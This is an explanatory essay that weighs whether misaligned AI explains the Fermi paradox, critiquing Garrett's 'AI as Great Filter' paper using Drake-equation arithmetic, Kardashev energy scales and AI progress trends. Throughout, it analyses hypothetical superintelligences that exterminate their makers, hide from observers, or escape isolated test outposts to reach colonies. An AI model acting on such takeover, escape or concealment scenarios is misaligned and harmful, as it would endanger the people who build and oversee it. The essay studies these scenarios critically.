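# Could misaligned AI explain the Fermi paradox? Civilisations that fail before building Dyson swarms

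## The silent sky, the Great Filter and the Kardashev scale

Astronomers have found no sign of a technological civilisation other than humanity's. One proposed explanation is that civilisations build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) before they can harness the energy of their star, and that the AI then destroys or permanently stalls them. Garrett (2024) argued in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that this could limit the typical lifespan of a technical civilisation to less than 200 years.

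The AI in such accounts is usually misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not endorse. Often it is also a superintelligence (ASI), which far exceeds its makers in practically every cognitive task. Whether such a failure could explain why we see no other civilisations depends on older ideas about why we should expect to see them.

### Fermi's question and Hart's argument

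The Fermi paradox is that civilisations have had many places and a long time to arise, yet we see no sign of any others. The name comes from a lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, where the physicist Enrico Fermi asked, "Where is everybody?" Fermi never published anything on the subject. In *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, Gray (2016) concluded from letters the three surviving lunch companions wrote in 1984 that Fermi was doubting whether anyone can travel between the stars, not whether extraterrestrials exist. One of the three, Herbert York, remembered Fermi suggesting that interstellar flight might be impossible, or never worth the effort, or that "technological civilization doesn't last long enough for it to happen". The AI hypothesis is a later version of that last suggestion.

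Twenty-five years later, Hart (1975) made the argument that gives the paradox its force, in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*. He started from what he called Fact A, that no intelligent beings from space live on Earth now, and asked how long a determined civilisation would need to get here. Suppose it sends ships at a tenth of the speed of light to the hundred nearest stars, and each colony later does the same. Hart calculated that a fusion rocket could do this with about nine times its own weight in fuel, including fuel for braking. The frontier would then cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or roughly twice that if each colony pauses between voyages for about as long as a voyage takes. Hart rounded this up to 2 million years, while the Galaxy is some 10 billion years old, or 5,000 times older. If visitors are absent only because they have not had time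 to get here, then the first starfaring species took about 10 billion years to appear and humanity followed less than 2 million years later. Hart thought that too great a coincidence and concluded that nobody else is out there.

Even slow probes would have had time to spread across the Galaxy. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler extended the argument to self-replicating probes (also called von Neumann probes), spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material. He estimated that, with the rockets of the day, they could explore or colonise the Galaxy in under 300 million years. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019) gives the same figure as an upper limit, based on the motion of stars. Stars drift relative to one another, typically at about 30 kilometres per second and at about 100 for the fastest, and carry any settlements with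 them. However slow or short-ranged the probes are, a settled star moving at 100 kilometres per second covers the Galaxy's 100,000 light-years in about 300 million years, or about 3% of the Galaxy's age. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that three quarters of the stars in the Galaxy's habitable zone are older than the Sun, so civilisations around them could have had a long head start on ours.

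Gray is right that this is not strictly a paradox. Hart's conclusion assumes that interstellar travel is feasible, that colonists would fill the Galaxy quickly, that they would settle Earth, and that their colonies would last for many millions of years. Any of these assumptions might be false. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues found that if settlements die out after a time and good worlds are scarce, the Galaxy can reach a steady state in which some regions stay empty for long periods while others are inhabited. Earth could be in one of the empty regions, or it could have been settled so long ago that geology has erased the evidence. Vidal and colleagues add that hardly anyone has searched the Solar System for probes.

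These objections seriously weaken the argument "they are not here; therefore they do not exist", but they do less to explain why we see no sign of civilisations elsewhere in the sky. If Earth lies in a gap in a settled galaxy, we could still point telescopes at the settled parts, and whether we would notice anything depends on what the settlers build. The AI hypothesis therefore has to explain both the absence of visitors and the lack of visible activity around distant stars and in other galaxies.

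### The Great Filter

In *The Great Filter*, the economist Hanson (1998) described the problem without relying on any story about aliens' motives. He listed the steps from dead matter to a civilisation that spreads across the universe: the right kind of star system, a reproducing molecule such as RNA, simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity's present stage, and what he called a colonisation explosion. The Great Filter is whatever step or steps stop almost all matter from becoming a lasting civilisation that expands through space.

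A little arithmetic shows how strong it has to be. Write N for the number of stars whose colonists could have reached or visibly altered the part of the universe humans can see, and p₁, p₂ and so on for the chance of getting through each step once the one before is complete. The expected number of visible expansions is then

N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

and since nobody sees any, this number cannot be much more than one. Hanson put N at a billion trillion, or 10²¹, so the chances multiplied together must come to about 10⁻²¹ or less. That sounds absurdly small, but it does not take a miracle at any single point. Hanson counted about eleven candidate hurdles, and eleven hurdles that each let through one case in a hundred multiply to 10⁻²².

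From the silence we can infer that the product of these factors is small, but not which of them is small. An early filter lies mostly before humanity's present stage, perhaps because life almost never starts or almost never gets beyond single cells. In that case humanity has already passed the hardest steps. If the filter is late, it lies mostly after the present stage, so many worlds reach something like the twenty-first century but almost none get much further. AI as a cause of the silence would be a late filter, between the last two entries on Hanson's list.

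Because the factors trade off against one another, evidence that past steps were easy makes it more likely that a hard step lies ahead. If a probe found fossils on Mars of cells that had arisen independently of life on Earth, the start of life would look easy, and some later step, possibly one still ahead of us, would have to be less likely than we had thought. Hanson drew the same conclusion about a radio signal from another civilisation, which would show that the filter up to the radio age is weaker than it might have been.

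The steps behind us could have been very hard even though Earth got through all of them in 4.5 billion years. Hanson illustrated this with a thought experiment in which you have one hour to open five locks in order by trial and error, and they would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. You nearly always fail, but in the rare hours when you succeed, the last three locks take on average 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours, so the 100-hour lock looks no harder than the 10-hour one. Similarly, every observer lives on a planet where evolution completed all the steps, so the fossil record cannot show how hard the hard ones were. Hanson thought most of the filter probably lay in these biological steps. That explanation doesn't require anything to go wrong with AI, and it is the main rival to the AI hypothesis.

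A late filter also has to be permanent. The fall of Rome would not count, since Europe recovered within about a thousand years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out, in an article discussed in Centauri Dreams' *The ‘Great Filter’ Tackles Fermi* (2008), that a thousand years is short for a civilisation that might last for millions. A war or an AI disaster that sets a planet back to the Bronze Age would not explain the silent sky if the survivors, or whatever evolves after them, can try again.

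### The Kardashev scale and its several Type Is

Writers on the subject usually measure a civilisation's progress by its Kardashev type, which ranks it by the power it uses. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed three types in 1964, while estimating how strong a radio transmitter another civilisation could run. Carl Sagan later set the types a factor of ten billion apart in power and allowed decimal values between them.

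| Type | Kardashev's figure, 1964 | Sagan's scale | Roughly the power available to |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4 × 10¹² W | 10¹⁶ W | a planet (for Kardashev, humanity in 1964) |
| II | 4 × 10²⁶ W | 10²⁶ W | a star |
| III | 4 × 10³⁷ W | 10³⁶ W | a galaxy |

Sagan's version comes down to a formula,

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

where P is the civilisation's power in watts. Each whole step in K multiplies the power by 10¹⁰.

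The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply for 2025 at just over 600 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), an average of about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. The logarithm is 13.28, so humanity's K is (13.28 − 6)/10, or about 0.73. Sagan put humanity at "something like Type 0.7" in 1973, so the value has hardly changed in half a century of growth. Closing the remaining gap of 0.27 to Type I would mean multiplying the world's energy supply by more than 500, which would take about 370 years at last year's growth rate of 1.7%.

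"Type I" has several meanings. *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) traces the term's history. Kardashev defined a Type I civilisation in 1964 as one at a "level close to the level presently attained on the earth", which is K = 0.66 on Sagan's scale. Humanity was therefore Type I by definition that year, and it now uses nearly five times as much power. In the popular definition, which came later, a Type I civilisation commands all the sunlight that falls on its planet. The earliest known instance of this definition dates from 1994. For the Earth, it would mean about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, or K = 1.12. The engineer Robert Zubrin uses a looser definition, in which a Type I civilisation has mastered all its planet's resources. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) adopts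 Zubrin's definition and counts humanity as nearly Type I.

The choice of scale changes what it means to say that civilisations fail "between Type I and Type II". On Kardashev's definition, humanity is between the two types today, so an AI disaster next year would count as such a failure. On Sagan's scale, the same disaster would come well before Type I. A failure between the types would happen to a civilisation using hundreds of times as much power as humanity does now, and quite possibly already working across its planetary system. Sagan's scale is easier to reason with because its steps are fixed powers that do not depend on Earth's energy use in 1964. On that scale, humanity is building advanced AI before reaching Type I, and is using only a small part of its energy to do so. Gurses estimates that the world's data centres accounted for 0.7% of the total energy supply in 2025.

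*Kardashev's Classification at 50+* (2016) warns against taking the energy values of the Kardashev types literally. It treats the scale mainly as a rough guide to how detectable a civilisation might be, which is the use that matters for the Fermi paradox.

### What a Type II civilisation would look like

The best-known way to reach Type II is a Dyson swarm, many solar collectors orbiting a star and capturing much of its light. The physicist Freeman Dyson described the idea in 1960 as a shell two or three metres thick, made from the material of Jupiter. Many readers pictured a solid ball, but according to *Viability of a Dyson Swarm as a Form of Dyson Sphere* (2021), Dyson soon clarified that "a solid shell or ring surrounding a star is mechanically impossible" and that he had meant many separate objects, each on its own orbit. A swarm can grow piece by piece and keep working if some parts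 break.

A swarm cannot hide its energy use by being efficient. The energy it absorbs as starlight has to leave again as infrared heat, or the collectors would heat up until they melted. *Dyson Spheres* (Wright, 2020) therefore uses the older term "Dyson sphere" for any collection of artificial material around a star that gives off significant waste heat, whatever its shape or purpose and whoever lives there.

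Such waste heat is a technosignature, an observable sign of technology. The astronomer Jill Tarter coined the word in 2007 to cover more than the radio signals that had dominated the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). An artefact on the Moon or a laser pulse would also count. Vidal and colleagues note that a technosignature need not be deliberate and can outlast its makers by geological ages.

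### Whether the makers survive, and whether anything expands

Whether a civilisation survives the AI it builds is a separate question from whether anything visible spreads out from its home system afterwards. People who discuss AI and the Fermi paradox often conflate the two, but only the answer to the second can explain what astronomers see.

The makers of an AI might survive but never expand, for instance because the AI keeps them permanently at home. Or they might die while the AI goes on to gather matter and energy beyond its home planet. That would be a catastrophe for the makers, but to distant astronomers the AI's Dyson swarms would look much like theirs. The hypothesis therefore works only if AI causes a silent collapse, in which a civilisation ends or permanently stalls and nothing detectable expands from its home system afterwards.

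Garrett's paper shows how easily the two questions can be confused. Garrett describes a superintelligence that eliminates its parent civilisation, perhaps with an engineered virus, and concludes that both the biological civilisation and its machine successor may perish. He also observes that a post-biological civilisation would be "especially well-adapted to space exploration" and could spread through the Galaxy. If so, the loss of the parent civilisation does not explain the silent sky unless something stops the machines as well. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) develops this objection, arguing that once a civilisation has advanced AI and industry that runs itself, it is hard to explain why it would not send out at least some quiet probes.

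The older literature already treated AI as a means of expansion. Tipler's self-replicating probe was to carry a machine "with intelligence comparable to the human level", and Hanson thought the travellers might be machine intelligences weighing less than a kilogram. Neither argument requires the original species to be aboard. Hanson also remarked that if there are other, very different routes to expanding life, the puzzle gets worse, because the filter along the familiar route must then be even stronger. An AI that outlives its makers seems to be such a route.

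## Garrett's argument that AI ends civilisations within two centuries

The best-known case for AI as a late filter is a paper Michael Garrett published in *Acta Astronautica* in June 2024. Garrett is a radio astronomer who directs the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics in Manchester and works on SETI surveys, so he considers AI as a possible reason those surveys keep finding nothing. The paper is short and mostly qualitative. Garrett uses a series of premises about AI to estimate how long civilisations last, then uses that lifetime in a one-line calculation of the expected number of civilisations in the Galaxy.

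### From AI to a lifetime of 100 to 200 years

Garrett assumes that technical civilisations arise elsewhere in the Milky Way, and that each develops AI, and later superintelligence, early in its technical history. The second assumption is a reasonable guess, since a species that builds radio telescopes will probably build computers too, but the only evidence for it comes from Earth.

The first danger comes before superintelligence. Rival groups weaponise AI to outdo one another, and systems that make decisions faster than their commanders can think may escalate a conflict far beyond what anyone intended. Garrett's example is a global nuclear war that destroys both the civilisation and its AI.

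A civilisation that gets past this must then deal with artificial superintelligence (ASI). Ordinary AI may need people to keep it running, but Garrett finds it hard to imagine that ASI would. Living things use a lot of energy and space, and an ASI focused on efficient computation might see its makers as a nuisance and get rid of them. Garrett also thinks the makers are unlikely to stay useful by merging with their machines through brain implants, because bodies need complex maintenance, process information slowly and wear out.

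The argument so far assumes that a civilisation and its AI share one planet. If a civilisation had settled several planets and AI went wrong on one, the others might survive and learn from the failure. Isolated outposts could even be used to test new AI systems. But Garrett thinks the settlements will come too late. Superintelligence may be only a few decades away, while a self-sustaining settlement on another planet could take many decades or even centuries. AI improves with data and processing power, whereas spaceflight is limited by energy, materials and a hostile environment. He expects AI to advance faster than space settlement in every technical civilisation.

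Garrett argues that civilisations collapse after they build AI but before they have anywhere else to live. He puts the communicating lifetime of a typical civilisation, L, at 100 to 200 years.

Several of these premises establish only that something may happen, while the conclusion requires it to happen nearly everywhere. Garrett comes closest to justifying that step when he discusses regulation. He thinks effective control will be "very difficult, if not impossible" because countries have different priorities, some will be tempted to bend any rules they agree to, and the technology moves faster than the rules do. That is a plausible worry about Earth's governments in the 2020s, but it is much less clear that it applies to every species that builds computers.

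### The Drake equation and Garrett's numbers

L is the last term of the Drake equation, which the radio astronomer Frank Drake wrote down for a meeting at Green Bank, West Virginia, in 1961. According to *The Grass of the Universe* (2024), he meant it to organise the meeting's agenda. It reads

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_t × L

where N is the number of civilisations in the Galaxy that are sending out radio signals at any one time. The first three terms are astronomical: R* is the number of stars that form each year, f_p the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e the average number of planets in each system that suit life. The next three are the fraction of those planets on which life starts (f_l), the fraction of living planets that produce intelligence (f_i), and the fraction of those that go on to develop radio technology (f_t). Multiplied together, the six terms give the rate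 at which new civilisations appear. Multiplying a rate of arrival by a length of stay gives the number present, just as a shop that gets two customers a minute, each staying ten minutes, has about twenty people in it.

Garrett takes the three astronomical terms to multiply to about 0.1 per year, or one suitable planet every ten years. For the biological and social terms he uses a combined value of 0.1, so that one suitable planet in ten ends up with a radio civilisation. Together they give one new civilisation per century:

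N ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 L

With L between 100 and 200 years, N is between one and two.

The astronomical figure is fairly well established, but the second 0.1 is close to a guess. Garrett calls it highly optimistic and notes that biologists prefer values many orders of magnitude smaller. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) describes the whole equation as an order-of-magnitude heuristic that people often use to justify SETI. Short lifetimes are needed to explain the silence only if civilisations commonly arise. If one suitable planet in a million produced a radio civilisation, instead of one in ten, N would be 10⁻⁷ L, and civilisations could last ten million years each with only about one in the Galaxy at a time.

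### What the radio silence allows

Garrett argues that the null results of radio surveys are consistent with only one or two civilisations existing in the Galaxy at a time. If other civilisations leak radio waves as faintly as ours does, we would struggle to detect them even around nearby stars. A directed signal such as a military radar beam can be detected from much further away, but large radio telescopes observe only a tiny patch of sky at once, and they are very unlikely to be pointing at one of a handful of sources in the Galaxy. He thinks a fair test would need an instrument that monitors nearly the whole sky.

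He is right about this, but surveys this limited would also miss a much larger population. At Garrett's birth rate, a lifetime of 5,000 years would mean fifty civilisations at a time. Spread evenly over a disc 100,000 light-years across, they would be roughly 12,000 light-years apart, and nobody on Earth would have noticed their leakage either. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) similarly argues that sixty years of listening without success is much weaker evidence than 6,000 years would be, and that knowing every term in the Drake equation would therefore still not settle the paradox.

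Rahvar and Rouhani (2026) also find a limit of 5,000 years in *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, using different optimistic inputs. They assume a million Earth-like planets, each habitable for about five billion years and each producing one technological civilisation in that time. A new civilisation then appears every 5,000 years on average, so no more than one exists at a time if each lasts 5,000 years or less. They stress that this is an upper bound, not a prediction. They also think lifetimes of up to about 100,000 years fit the silence, since two civilisations could overlap and still fail to find each other. Applying their one-at-a-time rule to Garrett's rate of one new civilisation per century lowers the limit to 100 years. Much of the apparent agreement between the short lifetime Garrett argues for and the silence therefore comes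 from his assumed birth rate.

Garrett himself has since got the same N from a much happier story. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, replaced L with a detection window τ, the time during which a civilisation uses technology that we are able to detect. He supposed that its technology improves exponentially at a rate α, and that we can detect it only between a lower level K_min and an upper level K_max (these are levels of technology, not Kardashev types). The window is then

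τ = (1/α) × ln(K_max / K_min)

If technology improves a millionfold between the two levels, the logarithm is about 14. A civilisation whose technology doubles every five years has an α of 0.14 per year and stays detectable for about 100 years. If AI shortens the doubling time to one year, that falls to about 20 years. The civilisation may survive long afterwards, using something better than radio. Garrett calls this a "transcendence filter" and offers it as an alternative explanation to rarity and self-destruction.

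A value of 100 to 200 years in the last term of the Drake equation could therefore mean either that civilisations die or that they thrive but stop using radio, and the surveys cannot distinguish between the two. The newer explanation, that they stop using radio, accounts less well for the absence of Dyson swarms, because according to the same paper these should last for millions of years and give off infrared heat throughout.

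Garrett's 2024 paper also cites the absence of Type II and Type III civilisations, from which he infers a filter that stops civilisations "within a few centuries". But the absence of a Dyson swarm shows only that a civilisation stopped before building one, which could be long after it invented radio, so the figure of 100 to 200 years must have another basis.

### Where the 100 to 200 years come from

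Garrett writes in the paper that if AI disasters have to happen before any civilisation settles several planets, then L should be about 100 to 200 years. His hypothesis requires this, but he gives no calculation to show that L is that short. In an article for The Conversation, he gave a shorter estimate of under 100 years, explaining that humanity became able to exchange signals between the stars in about 1960 and that he expects ASI in about 2040. An L of 80 years would make N about 0.8, though he still writes of a handful of civilisations in the article. The estimate is based on one planet's timetable, relies on a forecast for the second date, and assumes that a civilisation dies as soon as ASI appears.

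One reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) complained that Garrett assumes his conclusion and then fits the reasoning to it, which is a fair criticism of how he treats the value of L.

A defender could repair this by deriving L from an annual risk, as *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) did for engineered diseases. In that model, E people are each able to end their civilisation, and each has a small chance P of doing so in any year. The chance that the civilisation is still transmitting after y years is about e^(−EPy). With a million such people and a chance of one in a billion each, the risk is 0.1% a year. If that risk stays constant, half of all civilisations fall silent within about 700 years, and only one in 10²⁴ is still transmitting after 56,000 years.

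For AI, the risk would begin some time after radio. If a civilisation transmits safely for T years and then faces a constant annual risk h, its average lifetime is

L = T + 1/h

If T is Garrett's 80 years, an L of 200 years requires a risk of about 0.8% a year, and an L of 100 years requires 5%. Neither figure is absurd, and a defender of the paper could at least argue for them openly.

It is harder to justify keeping the risk constant. A million people with access to deadly viruses are a standing danger, but the danger from superintelligence may be concentrated in the years when a civilisation first builds it. If a civilisation gets through those years with an AI it can trust, the annual risk could fall close to zero. Since L is an average, a few long-lived survivors would then largely determine it. Suppose that 99 civilisations in 100 die within two centuries and the last one survives for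 ten million years. The average lifetime is then about 100,000 years, and N is about 1,000. To keep L at 200 years, a defender has to argue either that the danger from AI never subsides or that almost no civilisation survives its arrival, which is hard to defend when Garrett's inputs imply roughly a hundred million civilisations over the Galaxy's history.

### The machines have to disappear as well

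Garrett's remark that machine civilisations would be well suited to spreading through the Galaxy creates more problems for his argument, because searches should then find the machines, as Centauri Dreams also objected. The reader who complained that Garrett assumes his conclusion added that he expects AI to help its makers with space technology, but apparently never to explore space on its own.

Only one of Garrett's two dangers explains why the AI would disappear too. A war fought with AI weapons could plausibly destroy the machines along with everyone else. The article in The Conversation relies on this version, in which competing military systems bring down the whole civilisation, "including the AI systems themselves". The other danger is a superintelligence that decides its makers are a nuisance and defeats them, and Garrett gives no mechanism that would make it die out afterwards.

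*Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) is one later attempt to supply the missing step. It proposes depopulation as the filter and suggests that machines will never become conscious, so they will remain tools and stop working once their makers are gone. This would remove the machines, but it's not obvious why they would need consciousness to keep working. A system that can plan and repair itself could go on mining asteroids without being conscious. An AI that stops when nobody is using it is also unlikely to exterminate its makers, so Garrett could not combine this explanation with his claim that ASI kills them.

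*The Dark Planet*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, defends a position closer to Garrett's. Its author had earlier proposed redefining L as the time a civilisation communicates before it creates an unaligned artificial general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and others objected that the Galaxy should then be full of Dyson spheres. The essay replies that a superintelligence might choose to stay dark, or that AI might stall before it can build anything around a star. Either suggestion would explain the silence, but both change the hypothesis. The first requires the AI to have a reason to hide, since its makers' death alone would not explain the silence, and the second means that superintelligence never arrives.

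Timing further limits the repairs to Garrett's argument. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, which answers Garrett directly, accepts that AI may destroy civilisations but puts the decisive threshold one step later, when a civilisation has industry beyond its home planet that can run, repair and extend itself. The paper's rough guess is that humanity is 50 to 200 years from that point. A collapse before then can be silent, while a later one may leave the machinery running. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, argues similarly that a filter does not solve the Fermi paradox if it strikes after a civilisation can build self-replicating probes, because the probes carry on without their makers. Ellery, an engineer who works on such machines, expects the technology within about a century of the invention of radio. If he is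 roughly right, a civilisation that lasts 200 years has time to launch them.

*Could AI be the Great Filter?* (Bailey, 2023), published a year before Garrett's paper, describes a scenario in which the machines survive. Mark Bailey, who headed a department at the National Intelligence University in the United States, wanted intelligence professionals to rank long-term risks by asking which of them could be the Great Filter. He arrived at AI largely by elimination. Natural disasters are too rare, since by one estimate they have less than a 1 in 14,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year. Climate change is slow enough to respond to, and nuclear weapons are hard to build and something we have "already survived". Advanced AI, by contrast, would amount to a second intelligent species on Earth, and he points to what happened to the Neanderthals when modern humans arrived.

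Bailey's elimination of the alternatives is weak. Earlier in the same paper, he warns that a species' survival is poor evidence that a danger is small, because an extinct species cannot report what happened to it. Yet he discounts nuclear war partly because humanity has survived the threat so far. He also doubts that the origin of life is rare, because Earth should be a typical planet, but Hanson's example of the five locks shows why Earth's history cannot settle how rare it is.

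Bailey suggests that the filter may be the "competitive AI offspring" of an older species, now moving through space and destroying any biological rivals that reveal themselves. This could explain why other species are silent. But such an AI would itself be expanding between the stars, and Bailey does not explain why we see no trace of it. He recommends considering a global moratorium on some forms of AI research.

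### Whether other planets would be a refuge

Garrett recommends regulating AI and settling other planets as soon as possible. This advice is in some tension with his explanation of the silence. If regulation or settlement can save humanity, it can presumably save some other civilisations too, and each one that survives weakens the explanation.

How much settlement would help depends on the threat. Distance protects well against nuclear war and fairly well against an epidemic, since symptoms would have months to appear on the way to Mars and the settlers could turn a ship away. It protects poorly against a superintelligence. A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars from Earth, and a settlement there would depend on computers that exchange data with Earth. If the settlers cut the link, the AI could send machines, which need no air or food and can withstand much harder acceleration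 than people. Another reader of Centauri Dreams thought that superintelligent AIs would reach any space colony before the colonists did. Garrett's idea of testing AI on isolated outposts has the same weakness, because it works only if the AI cannot escape.

Garrett needs an AI that cannot leave its planet, because he wants settlement to work as a defence and astronomers to see no sign of other civilisations. Such an AI would spare the settlements and leave nothing for astronomers to see after its makers died. An AI that can reach the settlements has already begun to spread beyond its home planet, and Garrett's superintelligence sounds much more like this kind.

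A defender can make most of the paper consistent by leaving superintelligence out. In this version, military AI well short of that level causes a war that kills its makers and leaves behind machines that cannot maintain themselves. The machines then stop, and settlements on other planets would be a refuge, so it matters that they come too late. A roughly constant annual risk is also easier to believe, since armed rivalry could last as long as there are rivals. But the AI need not be misaligned. It may do exactly what its commanders ask, which makes the hypothesis very similar to the much older idea that civilisations destroy themselves in nuclear wars. The war would also have to leave no survivors able to rebuild.

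## Why advanced AI would come before a Dyson swarm

Garrett compares the timing of AI with that of self-sustaining settlements on other planets, and those two could arrive fairly close together. A Dyson swarm is a much larger project than a settlement on Mars, and we can use growth rates to estimate how much further off it is.

### How long the climb takes

Suppose a civilisation starts from humanity's present power, about 2 × 10¹³ watts, and its energy use grows by a fraction a each year. The time it needs to reach a power of P watts is

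t = ln(P / (2 × 10¹³)) / ln(1 + a)

Humanity's power use would have to double about nine times to reach Type I on Sagan's scale (10¹⁶ watts), and 44 times to match the Sun's full output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, which is 19 trillion times present use.

| Growth in energy use | Years to 10¹⁶ W | Years to the Sun's full output |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 310 | 1,540 |
| 30% a year | 24 | 117 |
| 100% a year (doubling) | 9 | 44 |

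The first row roughly continues the historical growth rate. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts average growth in energy use since the industrial revolution at about 2% a year. However, its figures of 6,000 terawatt-hours in 1800 and 180,000 in 2022 imply nearer 1.5%, and at that rate energy use would take about 2,050 years to reach the Sun's output. The growth rates in the other two rows are far higher than the world economy has ever achieved, and they only make sense if machines do most of the work.

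A swarm that caught only part of the Sun's light could still be visible. At 2% growth, though, a swarm that caught 1% of the light would come only about 230 years sooner than one that caught all of it, so on the historical trend any large swarm is more than a thousand years away.

### The pace of AI

AI capabilities are growing much faster than energy use. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate horizons grow tenfold each year, while energy use growing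 at 2% a year takes 35 years to double.

AI is also speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI now helps with the research. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

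A long time horizon does not mean a model can do a whole job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly software work with clear success criteria, and that the human times come from people new to the project. Models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

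Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how models perform on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and he thinks the gap is growing. The trend seems more reliable than the individual measurements. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% however the human task times are treated, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

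Who is right matters a lot for planning the next five years, but makes little difference to whether advanced AI or a Dyson swarm comes first. A 41-fold gap is 5.4 doublings, which would take about 19 months at METR's rate, or 16 years if doublings on real work take ten times as long. Even if AI able to run an industrial economy took another two centuries, it would still arrive before civilisation reached Type I at 2% annual growth in energy use. At that growth rate, a Dyson swarm would come first only if AI stalled for over a thousand years while energy use kept rising.

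### Waste heat forces growth off the planet

Energy use could not climb that far on Earth anyway. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the planet can only get rid of heat by radiating it into space, which it does faster as it warms. Balbi and Lingam balance the heat coming in against the heat going out. If civilisation releases Q watts of waste heat per square metre of the planet's surface, and the planet absorbs F watts of sunlight per square metre, the temperature rises from T₀ by

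ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + Q/F)^(1/4) − 1]

For Earth, F is about 240 watts and T₀ is 288 kelvin (15 °C). Q is now 0.04 watts, compared with 2.7 from the greenhouse gases people have added, so waste heat is a negligible part of today's warming. At 10¹⁶ watts of waste heat, Q is about 20 and the planet warms by about 6 °C. Balbi and Lingam cite modelling in which a rapid rise of that size is enough to collapse global biodiversity. At about 9 × 10¹⁶ watts, the warming is 42 °C, close to the point where a planet starts losing its water to space. The formula leaves out other changes to the climate, so the real limits may be lower.

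These two thresholds correspond to K = 1.0 and K = 1.1, which limits planet-bound energy use to roughly Type I. Balbi and Lingam give a lower maximum, between 0.85 and 0.9. That is hard to reconcile with their temperature formula, because K = 0.9 means 2 watts per square metre and 0.6 °C of warming, which is too little to make a planet lose its oceans. The cause looks like a unit error. Their equation for the maximum uses the range of sunlight over which a planet can keep liquid water, and entering that range in watts per square metre gives a maximum near 1.2.

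Cutting waste heat tenfold through greater efficiency would delay overheating by only about 116 years at 2% growth, and by less than nine at 30%. Solar power on the ground adds less heat than nuclear power, since most of the sunlight would have warmed the planet anyway. But its supply is limited, and covering the whole Earth with perfect panels would warm the planet by about 27 °C by making its surface completely black. A civilisation could cool the planet with sunshades in orbit, but that would already require building on a large scale in space.

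A growing civilisation that reaches the ceiling can keep growing until it ruins its planet, stop growing, or take its industry into space. Only the last leads to a Dyson swarm. Either of the first two would explain the silence without AI. Balbi and Lingam cite ten scenarios for Earth a thousand years from now, and five of them have zero growth. The AI hypothesis therefore depends on there being civilisations that would have kept growing if their AI had not stopped them.

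### Why a swarm needs machines that run themselves

Collecting the Sun's whole output at Earth's distance would take about 2.8 × 10²³ square metres of collectors, or about 550 million times the surface area of the Earth. If ten billion people shared the work equally, each would have to build and maintain an area nearly the size of Africa. People could not do this by hand, however well organised, so machines would have to do the mining, manufacturing and repairs, and build more machines, with very little supervision.

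If nobody can build a Dyson swarm without advanced automation, the AI hypothesis is stronger in one respect. A Great Filter has to stop nearly every civilisation, and most proposed disasters are easy to imagine avoiding. A civilisation might never invent nuclear weapons, for example, or might invent them under a single world government. But every civilisation that would have become visible by building a swarm has to develop advanced automation first. A species that refuses to develop AI would not build a swarm either. It would stay small and hard to detect, though AI would not have killed it.

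Automation does not necessarily lead to dangerous AI. Bacteria copy themselves without any intelligence, and a patient civilisation might build simple replicating machines that follow a fixed programme. A factory that works only with known ores in known places would need less judgement than a general-purpose AI. Still, humanity is building general AI long before it has any replicating factories, and a species able to design such factories could probably build general AI too.

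### The same automation shortens the wait

AI would also speed up construction of the swarm, which is a problem for the hypothesis. Davidson and Hadshar (2025) try to estimate by how much in *The Industrial Explosion*, which they describe as a rough research note. They work at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They expect AI to automate cognitive work first, because data on it is plentiful and a finished AI system can run in millions of copies at once, while robots would take years to manufacture even with a perfect design.

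In their first stage, AI directs human workers through phones and sensors and reorganises whole firms. They guess that this could produce a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in physical output. Next, robots take over the physical work, including making robots, so each new robot can help build more. In the last stage, very small machines replicate much faster than large ones.

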